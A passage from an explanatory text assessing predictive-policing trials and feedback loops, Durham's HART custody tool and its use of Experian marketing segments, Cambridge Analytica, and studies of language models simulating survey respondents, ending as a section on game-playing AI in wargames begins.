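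In three Los Angeles police divisions, a random draw each day decided whether officers received the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They went to the boxes on the map when they had time and did whatever they thought best there. The trial covered 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013.

The algorithm was more accurate than the analysts in all three places. When officers did not have its map, its boxes contained 1.4 times as many of the target crimes as the analyst's in Maidstone, 1.7 times as many in Sevenoaks and 2.2 times as many in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. It also saved the hours that analysts spent making their maps.

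Aftershocks probably contributed little to this advantage. In Southwest, 97 per cent of the algorithm's boxes reappeared the next day and 62 per cent were still there a month later, compared with 27 and 3 per cent of the analyst's. Boxes that followed fresh burglaries would have moved more. Most of the advantage seems to have come from the background term, which mostly reflects the past year's crimes in each box. The researchers showed that the algorithm beat maps of the past three and seven days' crimes, but did not test it against a plain count of the past year's. They cite earlier work in which a related model beat maps of long-term hotspots for homicide. Without the same comparison for burglary, the trials can't show that the equation from seismology was needed.

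The researchers estimated the effect on crime by relating each day's burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. With the algorithm's map, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that meant 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a reduction of 7.4 per cent. The estimated effect with the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant.

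This evidence is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because the random draw decided which map officers carried but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers may have had less free time on days with a lot of crime, which would produce the same pattern even if the patrols prevented nothing. The draw does allow a fair comparison of algorithm days with analyst days, and the difference is tiny. Foothill division had 346 target crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. A trial of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few per cent, so these counts don't show that the algorithm had no effect.

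CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates the method "Promising" and describes its advantage over the analysts' maps as statistically significant. But the developers, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, wrote in their 2018 paper *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm had reduced crime more than the analysts had. They are right, because the difference between the two estimated effects is about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7.

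Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, the trial's first and last authors, co-founded PredPol, and three of their co-authors sat on its advisory board. They disclose this in the paper. The random draw and the identical maps make it hard for these ties to affect the counts, but the ties could have affected which baselines the researchers chose and which result they emphasised.

### 23,631 predictions in Plainfield

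PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup tested its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* reported that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions from 2018 matched a crime that someone later reported, a success rate below 0.5 per cent. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 per cent for burglary. Geolitica did not respond to the findings.

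A prediction counted as a match only if the right type of crime happened in the right place during a shift of about 11 hours. The Markup enlarged the boxes slightly, which favoured the software, and left out the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box, in case the visit had deterred a crime. Police officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols, so Plainfield was in effect an unplanned silent trial.

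These results seem to conflict with the trials because the two measure different things. The table makes them comparable by counting each box once per shift. The box totals for the trials are approximate.

| Place | Boxes | Target crimes caught | Crimes per 100 boxes | Share of all target crimes | Analyst's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 2,320 | 60 | 2.6 | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks | 2,320 | 39 | 1.7 | 6.8% | 4.0% |
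| Southwest Los Angeles | 4,680 | 46 | 1.0 | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Plainfield | 23,631 | 34 | 0.1 | 10% | not tested |

Even in the trials, at least 97 of every 100 boxes the algorithm flagged had no target crime, because a box covers roughly one city block for half a day and most blocks have no burglary on most days. The algorithm can therefore be wrong about nearly every box it flags and still predict twice as many crimes as an analyst.

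Geolitica issued too many predictions in Plainfield for a high success rate to be possible. It made about 80 a day, but the city had 336 crimes of the relevant types in nearly ten months. If each of those crimes had matched a different prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4 per cent. The share of crimes it predicted was similar to the share in the trials, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the areas, crimes and matching rules differed.

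The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it did not calculate how many crimes would have fallen in randomly chosen boxes, and it had no analyst's map or count of past crimes to compare the forecasts with. Without these comparisons, its analysis can't show whether the algorithm ranked places badly. The forecasts were still of little practical use to this police force, because an officer would have had to visit hundreds of boxes to be in the right place once. When police in Elgin, Illinois, a city about twice Plainfield's size, raised similar concerns, the company warned them that the software might not work well where there was little crime.

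### Seismographs and patrol cars

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a remark about why the model suits earthquakes better than crime: "you have seismographs everywhere – wherever an earthquake happens, you'll find it". Earthquake catalogues have gaps too, but the gaps don't depend on where rescue teams are sent. A crime enters police records only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it. According to official figures cited by The Markup, victims in the United States reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022. An earlier official report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than white and higher-income victims.

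Recorded crime is thus only a proxy for crime, and patrols can distort it. Officers may record offences that would otherwise have been missed, which makes a patrolled area look worse, or deter offences, which makes it look better. In Southwest Los Angeles, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of crimes when officers didn't have its map and 3.9 per cent when they did. Mohler and colleagues attribute the fall to deterrence, although a difference that small could be chance. If they are right, acting on a useful forecast lowers its measured accuracy. The equation has no term for patrols, so it can't separate either effect from a change in risk. Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and locations to future models.

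### A feedback loop in two districts

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. From now on, an incident enters the record only if a patrol finds it. If the police divide patrols in proportion to the record, 60 per cent of patrols go to A. Since crime is equal, about 60 per cent of new finds also come from A. After 100 more finds, the expected record is 120 to 80, the same ratio as before, so doubling the data has not helped the police learn that the districts have equal crime.

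If they send every patrol to the district with the longer record, all 100 finds come from A and the record becomes 160 to 40. A's share rises from 60 to 80 per cent and keeps rising towards 100. The way Los Angeles used PredPol was closer to this rule, because officers received only the 20 highest-ranked boxes.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the record in such loops as an urn of coloured balls. Each patrol is a draw from the urn, and each incident found adds another ball of the same colour. If crime rates are equal and patrols are sent in proportion to the record, A's share of the record settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting record. Starting from 60 and 40 incidents, A's share will usually end up between 50 and 70 per cent, but starting from 6 and 4 it could end up anywhere from about 30 to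 86 per cent, so a few early incidents can have a permanent effect.

The outcome is more extreme if crime rates differ. Suppose a patrol finds an incident on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. B should then get 52 per cent of patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that its share eventually reaches 100 per cent. This happens because B's share of new finds is always larger than its share of the record, so its share of the record keeps rising. The rise is extremely slow when the rates are this close. If the record starts at 60 to 40 in A's favour, a rough calculation suggests that B would not draw level until each district had about 3,500 recorded incidents.

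The process was much faster in a simulation based on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, where the rates differed more and old incidents dropped out of the record. One district ended up with every patrol within 1,000 days, when it should have had 57 per cent of them.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols. If people in both Oakland districts report crime in proportion to how much there is, and reports count as much as crimes the police find, the researchers' formula gives the district with more crime 60 per cent of patrols instead of 57. In the example with equal crime, such reports would eventually bring the record back to 50 to 50. But if A's residents report 60 incidents for every 40 that B's residents report, the record stays at 60 to 40. The researchers also simulated PredPol's published algorithm, and its forecasts remained unreliable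 even with many reported incidents.

They propose discarding some of the incidents that patrols find. If 60 per cent of patrols go to A, the police keep an incident found in A with a probability of 40 per cent and one found in B with a probability of 60 per cent. Incidents from both districts then enter the record at the same rate, since 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6. The correction changes the data that go into the forecasting program but not the program itself. The table shows the expected record in the example after 100 more finds.

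| How police divide patrols | Record, A to B | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 110 to 90 | 55% |
| In proportion to the record | 120 to 80 | 60% |
| In proportion, with the correction | about 84 to 64 | 57% |
| All to the district with the longer record | 160 to 40 | 80% |

The correction can't help if every patrol goes to A, because the police then learn nothing about B. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if, for instance, officers search people more readily in one district than in the other.

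### Oakland and the developers' replies

The Oakland data came from an earlier study that tested the PredPol algorithm on drug crime. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) combined a simulated population of the city with a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. The estimates were spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records contained about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent officers mostly to areas that were already over-represented in those records. Black residents would have been in targeted areas at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

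Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would increase the number of crimes found in targeted areas by 20 per cent and fed those crimes back into the algorithm. Its forecasts became more and more concentrated in the same places. This shows what the algorithm does if patrols find more crime, but Lum and Isaac did not measure the 20 per cent increase.

PredPol responded in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Brantingham and colleagues add that the Los Angeles trial used burglaries and car crime, which victims mostly report themselves. They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when analysts did. Arrests inside the boxes were about twice as common on algorithm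 days, but so were crimes, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Kristian Lum replies that the Oakland data also included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest. More importantly, any crime record will mislead if the share of crime it captures differs between neighbourhoods, whatever the reason.

The developers are right that the feedback loop should be much weaker for burglary than for drugs, but, as Lum points out, using reported crime doesn't remove unequal reporting. The comparison of arrests can't show whether the predictions were biased, because the analysts also worked from police information. If both maps reflected the same bias, the arrests would look alike. Brantingham and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their study whether the arrests themselves were biased, and that there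 may be reason for pessimism about applying the method to arrests or discretionary offences.

There is little evidence of the feedback loop in practice. An earlier investigation by The Markup found that PredPol's forecasts in 38 places fell disproportionately on poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. But in the 11 departments that shared arrest data, arrest rates in an area were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. The loop requires officers to act on the forecasts, and some departments, like Plainfield's, hardly did.

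### When retraining finds the wrong answer

In the data alone, a feedback loop looks like ordinary distribution shift, and the usual response is to retrain the model on newer records. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of when this works. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it can influence the outcome it predicts. D(m) is the data that appear once people use model m. The model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on D(m), so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if its error on D(m) is lower than any other model's error on the data that the other model would produce.

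*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of later work, describes many settings where repeated retraining leads to a stable model, as long as each new version doesn't change the data too much. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) counts Ensign and colleagues' policing model as a special case of the theory.

In the two-district example, a stable model can be badly wrong. If the model places all crime in A, the police patrol only there. Every newly recorded incident then comes from A, so the model's error on new records is zero and retraining changes nothing. By these definitions the model is stable and even optimal, although half the crime is in B. The theory measures error against recorded outcomes, so a fault in the recording doesn't count as error. A police force that checked its forecasts only against its own new records would have the same problem. To find the missing crime, it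 would need a survey of victims, which doesn't depend on patrols, or some patrols to randomly chosen places.

A forecast can change what happens only if someone sees it or acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is therefore too broad when it says that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. Plainfield's predictions, for example, went unused, so they changed nothing and were easier to test.

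### Place-based prediction up to 2026

The Los Angeles police ended their contract with PredPol, and in 2023 Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own product for directing patrols. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the crime-prediction code. CrimeSolutions now lists the aftershock programme as "Not Active".

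Demand had already shifted from forecasting to managing officers. Benbouzid describes how a PredPol box stayed red on the map until a patrol arrived, then turned blue, then green once officers had spent the recommended time there. A supervisor could use that display even if the forecasts were no better than last year's crime map. When Geolitica later offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, they chose the cheapest, which had no automated predictions.

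Other place-based methods are still in use. Risk terrain modelling, developed at Rutgers University, combines crime records with land-use data. In Newark, New Jersey, it linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces. These responses don't depend on patrols, so they are less likely to feed crimes newly discovered by police back into the data.

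*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also studied feedback, by modelling patrols in Baltimore. In one illustrated scenario, with 40 officers over 300 days, patrols were spread less evenly across neighbourhoods on the last day than on the first.

In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a West Midlands Police knife-crime prediction model as a deployed example of hotspot mapping. It warns of feedback loops and of an uneven increase in stop and search. The risk depends on which offences such a model counts, because police often learn of stabbings without patrolling but usually find a concealed knife by searching someone. A model trained on possession offences would therefore depend heavily on where officers had chosen to search.

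## Consumer profiles and simulated customers used in policing, politics and policy

Police forces try to predict what individual suspects will do, and one force in north-east England did so partly with categories that a data company had designed for marketing. Political campaigns buy the same kind of data, and some companies and policy analysts now ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. A marketing tool is worth paying for if it raises the average return over thousands of small decisions. Police forces and governments often need to be right about one person, or about how one group differs from another, and a tool can raise average returns without being accurate about either.

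### What doubling the response rate means

Suppose a company has 100,000 people on its mailing list, and 2 per cent of them would answer a letter. A marketing firm has grouped 10,000 of them into one *segment* because they live or shop in similar ways, and 4 per cent of that segment would answer. The segment's *lift*, its response rate divided by the overall rate, is 2. Each letter costs 50p and each reply is worth £20.

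| Who gets the 10,000 letters | Replies | Income | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People chosen at random | 200 | £4,000 | £5,000 | £1,000 loss |
| The segment | 400 | £8,000 | £5,000 | £3,000 profit |

Targeting the segment turns a loss into a profit even though 96 of every 100 members don't reply, because each unanswered letter costs only 50p. The company also misses 1,600 of the 2,000 people who would have replied, because they are outside the segment, but missing a letter does them little harm.

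Knowing that someone belongs to the segment hardly helps to predict what that person will do, because the best guess is "no reply" for members and non-members alike. Membership matters to the company only because a letter pays for itself when the chance of a reply exceeds 2.5 per cent (50p divided by £20), which falls between the reply rates of 2 and 4 per cent.

Now suppose the same percentages of suspects commit a serious offence within two years of an arrest. If police detained everyone in the segment, they would hold 24 people who would not have committed such an offence for each one who would. Someone willing to accept at most one needless detention for each justified one would require a probability of at least 50 per cent before detaining a suspect, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent should not change the decision. The lift is the same as in the mailing, but the threshold is far higher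 because the errors do more harm.

Group statistics can still inform decisions about individuals, as they do in every risk forecast. A 4 per cent risk may justify sending somebody a leaflet about a free clinic. A segment might also improve a forecast that relies mainly on better information about the person, which is how Durham Constabulary used one.

### Mosaic segments in a custody tool

In 2016 Durham Constabulary installed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to advise custody officers, who decide whether to detain, release or prosecute people after an arrest. The University of Cambridge, whose criminologists built HART with the force, says they trained it on about 104,000 custody records from a five-year period, each with a two-year follow-up. HART rates a suspect as high risk if it forecasts a serious offence such as murder or robbery in the next two years, moderate if it forecasts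 only a less serious offence, and low if it forecasts none.

HART is a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees that each sort cases by a series of simple questions and then vote on the answer. WIRED's *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* describes a 24-year-old man with a history of violence for whom 414 of the 509 votes were "high", 87 "moderate" and 8 "low". A court later convicted him of murder. His case shows that the forecast is a tally of votes, but a single case can't establish how accurate HART is.

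Only suspects whom HART rated as moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let those who completed it avoid a criminal conviction. A suspect wrongly rated as high risk could therefore lose that chance.

Most of HART's 34 predictors described the suspect's criminal history, but two described where the suspect lived. One was the first part of the postcode. Big Brother Watch's *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018) revealed that the other came from Mosaic, a product of the credit-reference company Experian. Mosaic sorts Britain's 50 million adults into 66 types using census returns, exam results, energy use, names and much else. Its handbook described the "Asian Heritage" type as extended families who lived in cheap terraced houses and mostly had low-paid jobs, and "Disconnected Youth" as "avid texters" with names like Liam and Chelsea.

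Mosaic has roots in social research. According to Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), its creator, Richard Webber, studied urban deprivation in the 1970s, then left academia for marketing and developed Mosaic for Experian. Durham's use of it brought a commercial version of this method back to the public sector.

HART's random forest used a Mosaic code only as a label, so its forecasts did not depend on whether the marketing description behind the code was true. The model learned from Durham's own records how often people with that code came back into custody. A suspect's forecast therefore drew on the arrest history of other people in similar homes and neighbourhoods. Like other police records, that history partly reflects where officers had been looking.

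### How accurate HART was

HART's accuracy fell with each new test.

| Cases | HART correct | Custody officers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, estimated while building the model | 68.5% | not compared |
| 2013 | 62.8% | not compared |
| September 2016 to October 2017, in live use | 53.8% | 52.2% |

The first two figures come from Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, also reports a larger drop for suspects who went on to commit a serious offence. HART's accuracy for this group fell from 72.6 per cent in the original data to 52.7 per cent in 2013. All these cases come from one police force, so HART was losing accuracy even without being moved elsewhere.

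The developers most wanted HART to avoid rating a suspect as low risk who then commits a serious offence. Sheena Urwin, who was the force's head of criminal justice, tested the model on 14,882 custody events from 2013 in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016) and put the rate of this error at 2 per cent. The developers kept the rate low by deliberately letting HART rate more people as high risk by mistake, so the 2 per cent partly reflects that choice. Any forecaster can reduce this error by rating fewer people as low risk.

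The live comparison comes from a preliminary report by Geoffrey Barnes, who led HART's development. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, gives the overall results and adds that HART identified 89.8 per cent of those who returned to custody for a serious offence, compared with 81.2 per cent for officers. The officers' figure is hard to believe, because Oswald and colleagues found that officers avoided predicting high risk, and according to Big Brother Watch, officers agreed with only 10 per cent of HART's high-risk ratings. The 89.8 and 81.2 per cent figures may describe some other measure.

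HART's accuracy was 53.8 per cent, while guessing at random among its three risk groups would be right about a third of the time. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled* called HART's accuracy no better than flipping a coin, but that comparison would suit a choice between two groups. A harder baseline is a rule that rates everyone as moderate risk, meaning they are expected to commit a less serious offence. HART placed just under half of suspects in that group. If a similar share did commit such an offence, the rule would be right almost half the time, a few percentage points less often than HART.

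HART still included Mosaic during the live comparison, since the force didn't drop it until 2018. The tool beat experienced officers by just 1.6 points overall. That figure is for the whole model, so it doesn't show what the Mosaic code contributed. To measure that, the developers would have to compare forecasts made with and without the code on the same new cases.

### Objections, replies and changes

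Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, called the profiles "crude and offensive" and objected to their use in decisions about people's freedom. It also argued that officers would find HART's bias towards high ratings hard to resist, because the tool was supposed to catch dangerous people they had missed. Early results suggest that officers could resist it. They agreed with HART only 55.5 per cent of the time and rated 61.4 per cent of suspects as moderate risk. But those officers had to record their own forecast whenever they used HART. Officers who see only the tool's rating might defer to it more.

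Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, had acknowledged that postcodes could be indirectly related to deprivation and feed a loop of policing and arrests. Andrew Wooff, a criminologist at Edinburgh Napier University, raised the same concern.

Urwin replied for the force that it had bought Mosaic to understand local communities and communicate with them better, and that the code was only one variable in HART's initial version. The custody sergeant always made the final decision. Choosing how to word a leaflet for a neighbourhood is close to what Mosaic was made for. Once the force had the data, using it to forecast a suspect's behaviour took little extra effort, but this was a different task in which mistakes could do much more harm.

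Barnes defended HART by arguing that developers can choose which errors to avoid. He also said the tool was relevant only to offences in Durham, because it used Durham's data.

Experian maintained that all the data it gathered complied with privacy rules, according to Big Brother Watch. Big Brother Watch (2019) reported that Experian later renamed several segments. "Asian Heritage" became "Large Family Living", and "Disconnected Youth" became "Youthful Endeavours" but kept the same description. Big Brother Watch considered the changes cosmetic. They would not have affected the forecasts of a tool like HART, because a random forest doesn't use the segment names. The forecasts would change only if Experian moved households from one segment to another.

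Durham police made larger changes. By early 2018 they were removing the plain postcode field, and they dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the exposé that April. Thompson reports that they stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing it under proper legal and ethical oversight. Fair Trials puts the end of its use in 2021 and says HART had assessed 12,200 people, many of them more than once. A buyer of ready-made segments can easily overlook the resources needed to maintain a model that uses them.

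### Cambridge Analytica

Political parties use consumer segments too. *Democracy disrupted?* (2018), a report by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that parties matched the electoral register with lifestyle categories from firms such as Experian to guess voters' opinions. The three main parties also used software that guessed people's ethnicity and age from their names, though some of these parties doubted that it was useful. The ICO examined whether the parties had obeyed the law and did not try to establish whether targeting works. It treated their heavy spending on targeted advertising as a sign that such advertising has potential, but this is weak evidence because organisations also spend money on tools that don't work.

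People often confuse these two questions in the case of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked on American election campaigns. In 2014 its parent company, SCL, contracted to buy data that the academic Aleksandr Kogan had collected through a Facebook personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the quiz, but it also collected data on their friends, and Facebook estimated the total at up to 87 million people. Kogan used people's Facebook "likes" to predict their personality traits and shared data on about 30 million American voters. Facebook had refused his request for extended access. The ICO later fined Facebook £500,000 and successfully prosecuted SCL for failing to comply with an enforcement notice.

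None of this shows that the predictions were accurate or changed anyone's vote. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that the company had mostly used well-known algorithms from free software libraries. Its models had some success with people in their training data, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate on new people. Internal messages showed that staff doubted the models' reliability and worried about the leadership's public claims. The company advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought was probably exaggerated. The ICO could not determine whether any specific campaign had used particular parts of Kogan's data.

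The misuse of the data was serious whether or not the models worked, but even an accurate personality score might be little help in persuading people. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.5 with a person's real personality, and personality has a correlation of 0.2 with their response to a certain advert. If the score carries no other relevant information, its correlation with the response is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. As with the mailing, that could still be worth money across millions of cheap adverts, but it is far from enough to work out how to influence a particular voter.

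### Language models as survey respondents

A *synthetic respondent* is a language model that answers survey questions as if it were a person with a given description. Marketers use them to test messages and estimate demand, and policy analysts use them to gauge how a population might react to a plan. A simulated survey takes minutes instead of the months a real one can take.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on questions that real people had already answered. Ten questions came from the General Social Survey of Americans and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The models were two versions of Claude and two of Llama, and even the largest were less capable than the best models now available. Each model received a person's demographic details, such as age, sex, education and either politics or country, and predicted that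 person's answer. The researchers sampled about 100 respondents per question.

The main baseline was a lookup table built from half of the real respondents, which returned the most common answer among people with similar details. On the American questions, it was right 58.9 per cent of the time. The best language model matched it, and a simple statistical model reached 62.2 per cent. On the world survey, the table was right about 39 per cent of the time, while the language models scored between 17 and 28 per cent. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the result.

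The table had an advantage because it contained real answers to the same questions, while the language models received none. The result therefore shows that simulation adds no information about individuals when a good survey already exists. When nobody has asked the question, researchers have no table to use instead, but they also can't check the simulation.

The models did much better at reproducing the overall spread of answers, especially when the researchers asked for a probability for each option instead of a single answer. This success can hide errors about groups. Chen and colleagues measure how far a characteristic determines people's answers with

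η² = variation between groups / total variation

It is 0 if every group has the same average answer and 1 if knowing a person's group is enough to know the answer. In this invented example, two political groups of equal size say whether they trust banks:

| | Group A trusts banks | Group B trusts banks | Everyone | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 45% | 55% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Simulated people | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.64 |

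The simulated total is exactly right, but a mild difference between the groups has become a deep division.

Chen and colleagues found errors of this size. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation (η²) in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10 per cent and 60 to 69 per cent. Small samples inflate η² because chance differences between groups are counted as real. But with seven political groups and 100 respondents, chance alone would produce an η² of only about 6 per cent, which can't explain the result for banks.

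The researchers then calculated how often a team would choose the wrong group if it used the simulated answers to find the group with the most extreme view, as a marketer choosing a target would. With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team would be wrong in 50 per cent of the American comparisons and 72 per cent of the international ones. In 28 per cent of the international comparisons, the simulated gap between groups was at least 25 points when the real gap was 10 or less. On one question, about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, education groups differed by less than 5 points in reality and by 74 in the simulation.

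The wrong-group rates may be less serious in practice than they sound. When real groups hardly differ, choosing the wrong one does little harm, and choices based on a survey of 100 real people would often be wrong too. The invented divisions are more serious for policy, because a government that believed them might design separate programmes for groups that want the same thing, or give up on a compromise that most people would accept.

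More capable models did not solve the problem, and Sonnet exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude model did. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about a tenth of both Claude models' answers to the American questions. But all these results concern *demographic prompting*, in which the prompt gives the model only a short list of facts about each person. They don't show how a model would do if it were given more information or trained on survey data.

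### Digital twins

A *digital twin* here is a language model that imitates one real person using detailed information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing news, and compared the people's answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes.

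The accuracy score measured how close each simulated answer was to the person's own answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, a simulated answer of 6 when the person said 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
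| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75 per cent is only two points higher than that of a model with no information about the person. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. The 500 answers raised the correlation, but it remained low.

If twins' answers have a correlation of 0.2 with those of the people they simulate, and both sets of answers follow bell curves, the twins would put two people in the right order about 56 per cent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. But a company that contacted the tenth of people whose twins gave the highest answers would reach a group about a third of a standard deviation above average. That might be a worthwhile gain for an advertiser, but such a weak correlation would be a poor reason to use a twin's answers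 in place of a person's in a public consultation.

The twins' average answers were also off by about 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of about ten real people would estimate the average roughly as well.

Other twins have done better. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. Across 60 combinations of model and method, the best accuracy was 78.8 per cent and the best correlation was 0.59. They also describe earlier twins, based on two-hour interviews, that predicted people's General Social Survey answers 83 per cent as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Twins given only demographic facts reached 74 per cent.

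Differences in the test questions probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann took theirs from the same survey that supplied the information about each person, and answers about work, family and household equipment often imply one another. Peng and colleagues used new studies with new materials, which is closer to how a company or government would want to use a twin. A good score on held-back questions from one survey is therefore weak evidence that a twin can predict the same person's response to an unfamiliar policy.

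### Three kinds of validity

Simulated answers can be wrong about individuals but right about something else a researcher needs. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, distinguish three kinds of validity and recommend testing the kind the intended use depends on. They tried this on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about artificial intelligence at work, with over 10,000 respondents in the 27 EU countries. They gave four language models detailed profiles that included people's occupations, finances and trust in institutions. For comparison, they trained conventional models on other respondents' real answers.

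| Validity | What must match | A use that needs it | Result for the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Each person's answer | Filling in a missing response | Correlations of 0.29 to 0.40, against 0.46 to 0.54 for trained models |
| Distributional | The average, spread and shape of all answers | Estimating how many people hold a view | Spread between 0.38 and 1.33 times the real one |
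| Substantive | Relationships between answers and personal characteristics | Comparing age groups or countries | Order mostly right, size of differences often wrong |

The conventional models were better at predicting individuals but worse at reproducing the spread of opinion. Their predictions varied only about half as much as real answers, while GPT-4.1 mini's answers had 79 to 85 per cent of the real spread. The conventional models' narrow spread is to be expected, because the safest prediction for a person is the average for similar people, which leaves out how those people differ. More spread is not always better. Grok's answers about AI in general varied more than people's did, and their average was too low.

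The most encouraging results were about groups. On general attitudes to AI and its expected effects, the correlation between real and simulated averages was mostly above 0.98 for age and education groups. The simulated data also identified at least seven of the ten characteristics that best predicted people's real answers. A researcher could use such a sample to choose which hypotheses to test or to try out a questionnaire before paying for a real survey.

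These correlations don't contradict Chen and colleagues' findings, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between groups. If three groups' real averages are 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 and a model gives 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the model's gaps are five times the real ones. In the Eurobarometer test, the simulated averages for education groups on general attitudes varied between 1.06 and 3.36 times as much as the real ones. A high correlation is also easier to get with only a few groups. Comparing countries was a harder test, and the correlations for general attitudes were between 0.48 and 0.73.

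The results also depended on the question. When the survey asked about specific uses of AI, such as monitoring workers or dismissing them automatically, all four models gave answers that were too negative on average. GPT-4.1 mini's correlation across countries fell from 0.48 for general attitudes to 0.19 for these uses, even though the survey and the information about each person were the same. A simulation that has passed a test on broad attitudes therefore needs another test before anyone uses it to predict support for a particular policy.

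## Game-playing AI applied to war and diplomacy

A simulated war is harder to check than a simulated survey, because researchers can put the survey's questions to real people but cannot start a war. Armed forces have nevertheless used wargames since the 1820s. After programs began to beat champions at Go and StarCraft, Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned a study of whether the same methods could play wargames. More recently, researchers have put language models in charge of simulated countries.

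Applying game-playing AI to war involves two transfers, from games to wargames and from wargames to war. A developer can test the first by having the program play a wargame, but it is much harder to test whether good play in a wargame would be good conduct in a war.

### What a game provides

AlphaZero, a program for Go, chess and shogi, learned by *self-play*. A self-play program plays a copy of itself to the end of the game, then adjusts its settings to make the winning side's moves more likely. Over millions of games, its play improves without human examples. The method relies on five conditions that a war may not meet.

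| Condition | How self-play uses it | In Go | In a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Lessons from one game hold in the next | Neither player can change them | Governments can break agreements, find allies or use new weapons |
| A complete list of moves | The program can compare the options | 361 points on the board | A commander may think of a move that is on nobody's list |
| An agreed score | It shows which moves to repeat | Win or loss | People disagree about how to weigh lives, territory and cost |
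| An accurate simulator | It shows what each move leads to | The rules are the simulator | Planners have to estimate morale and intentions |
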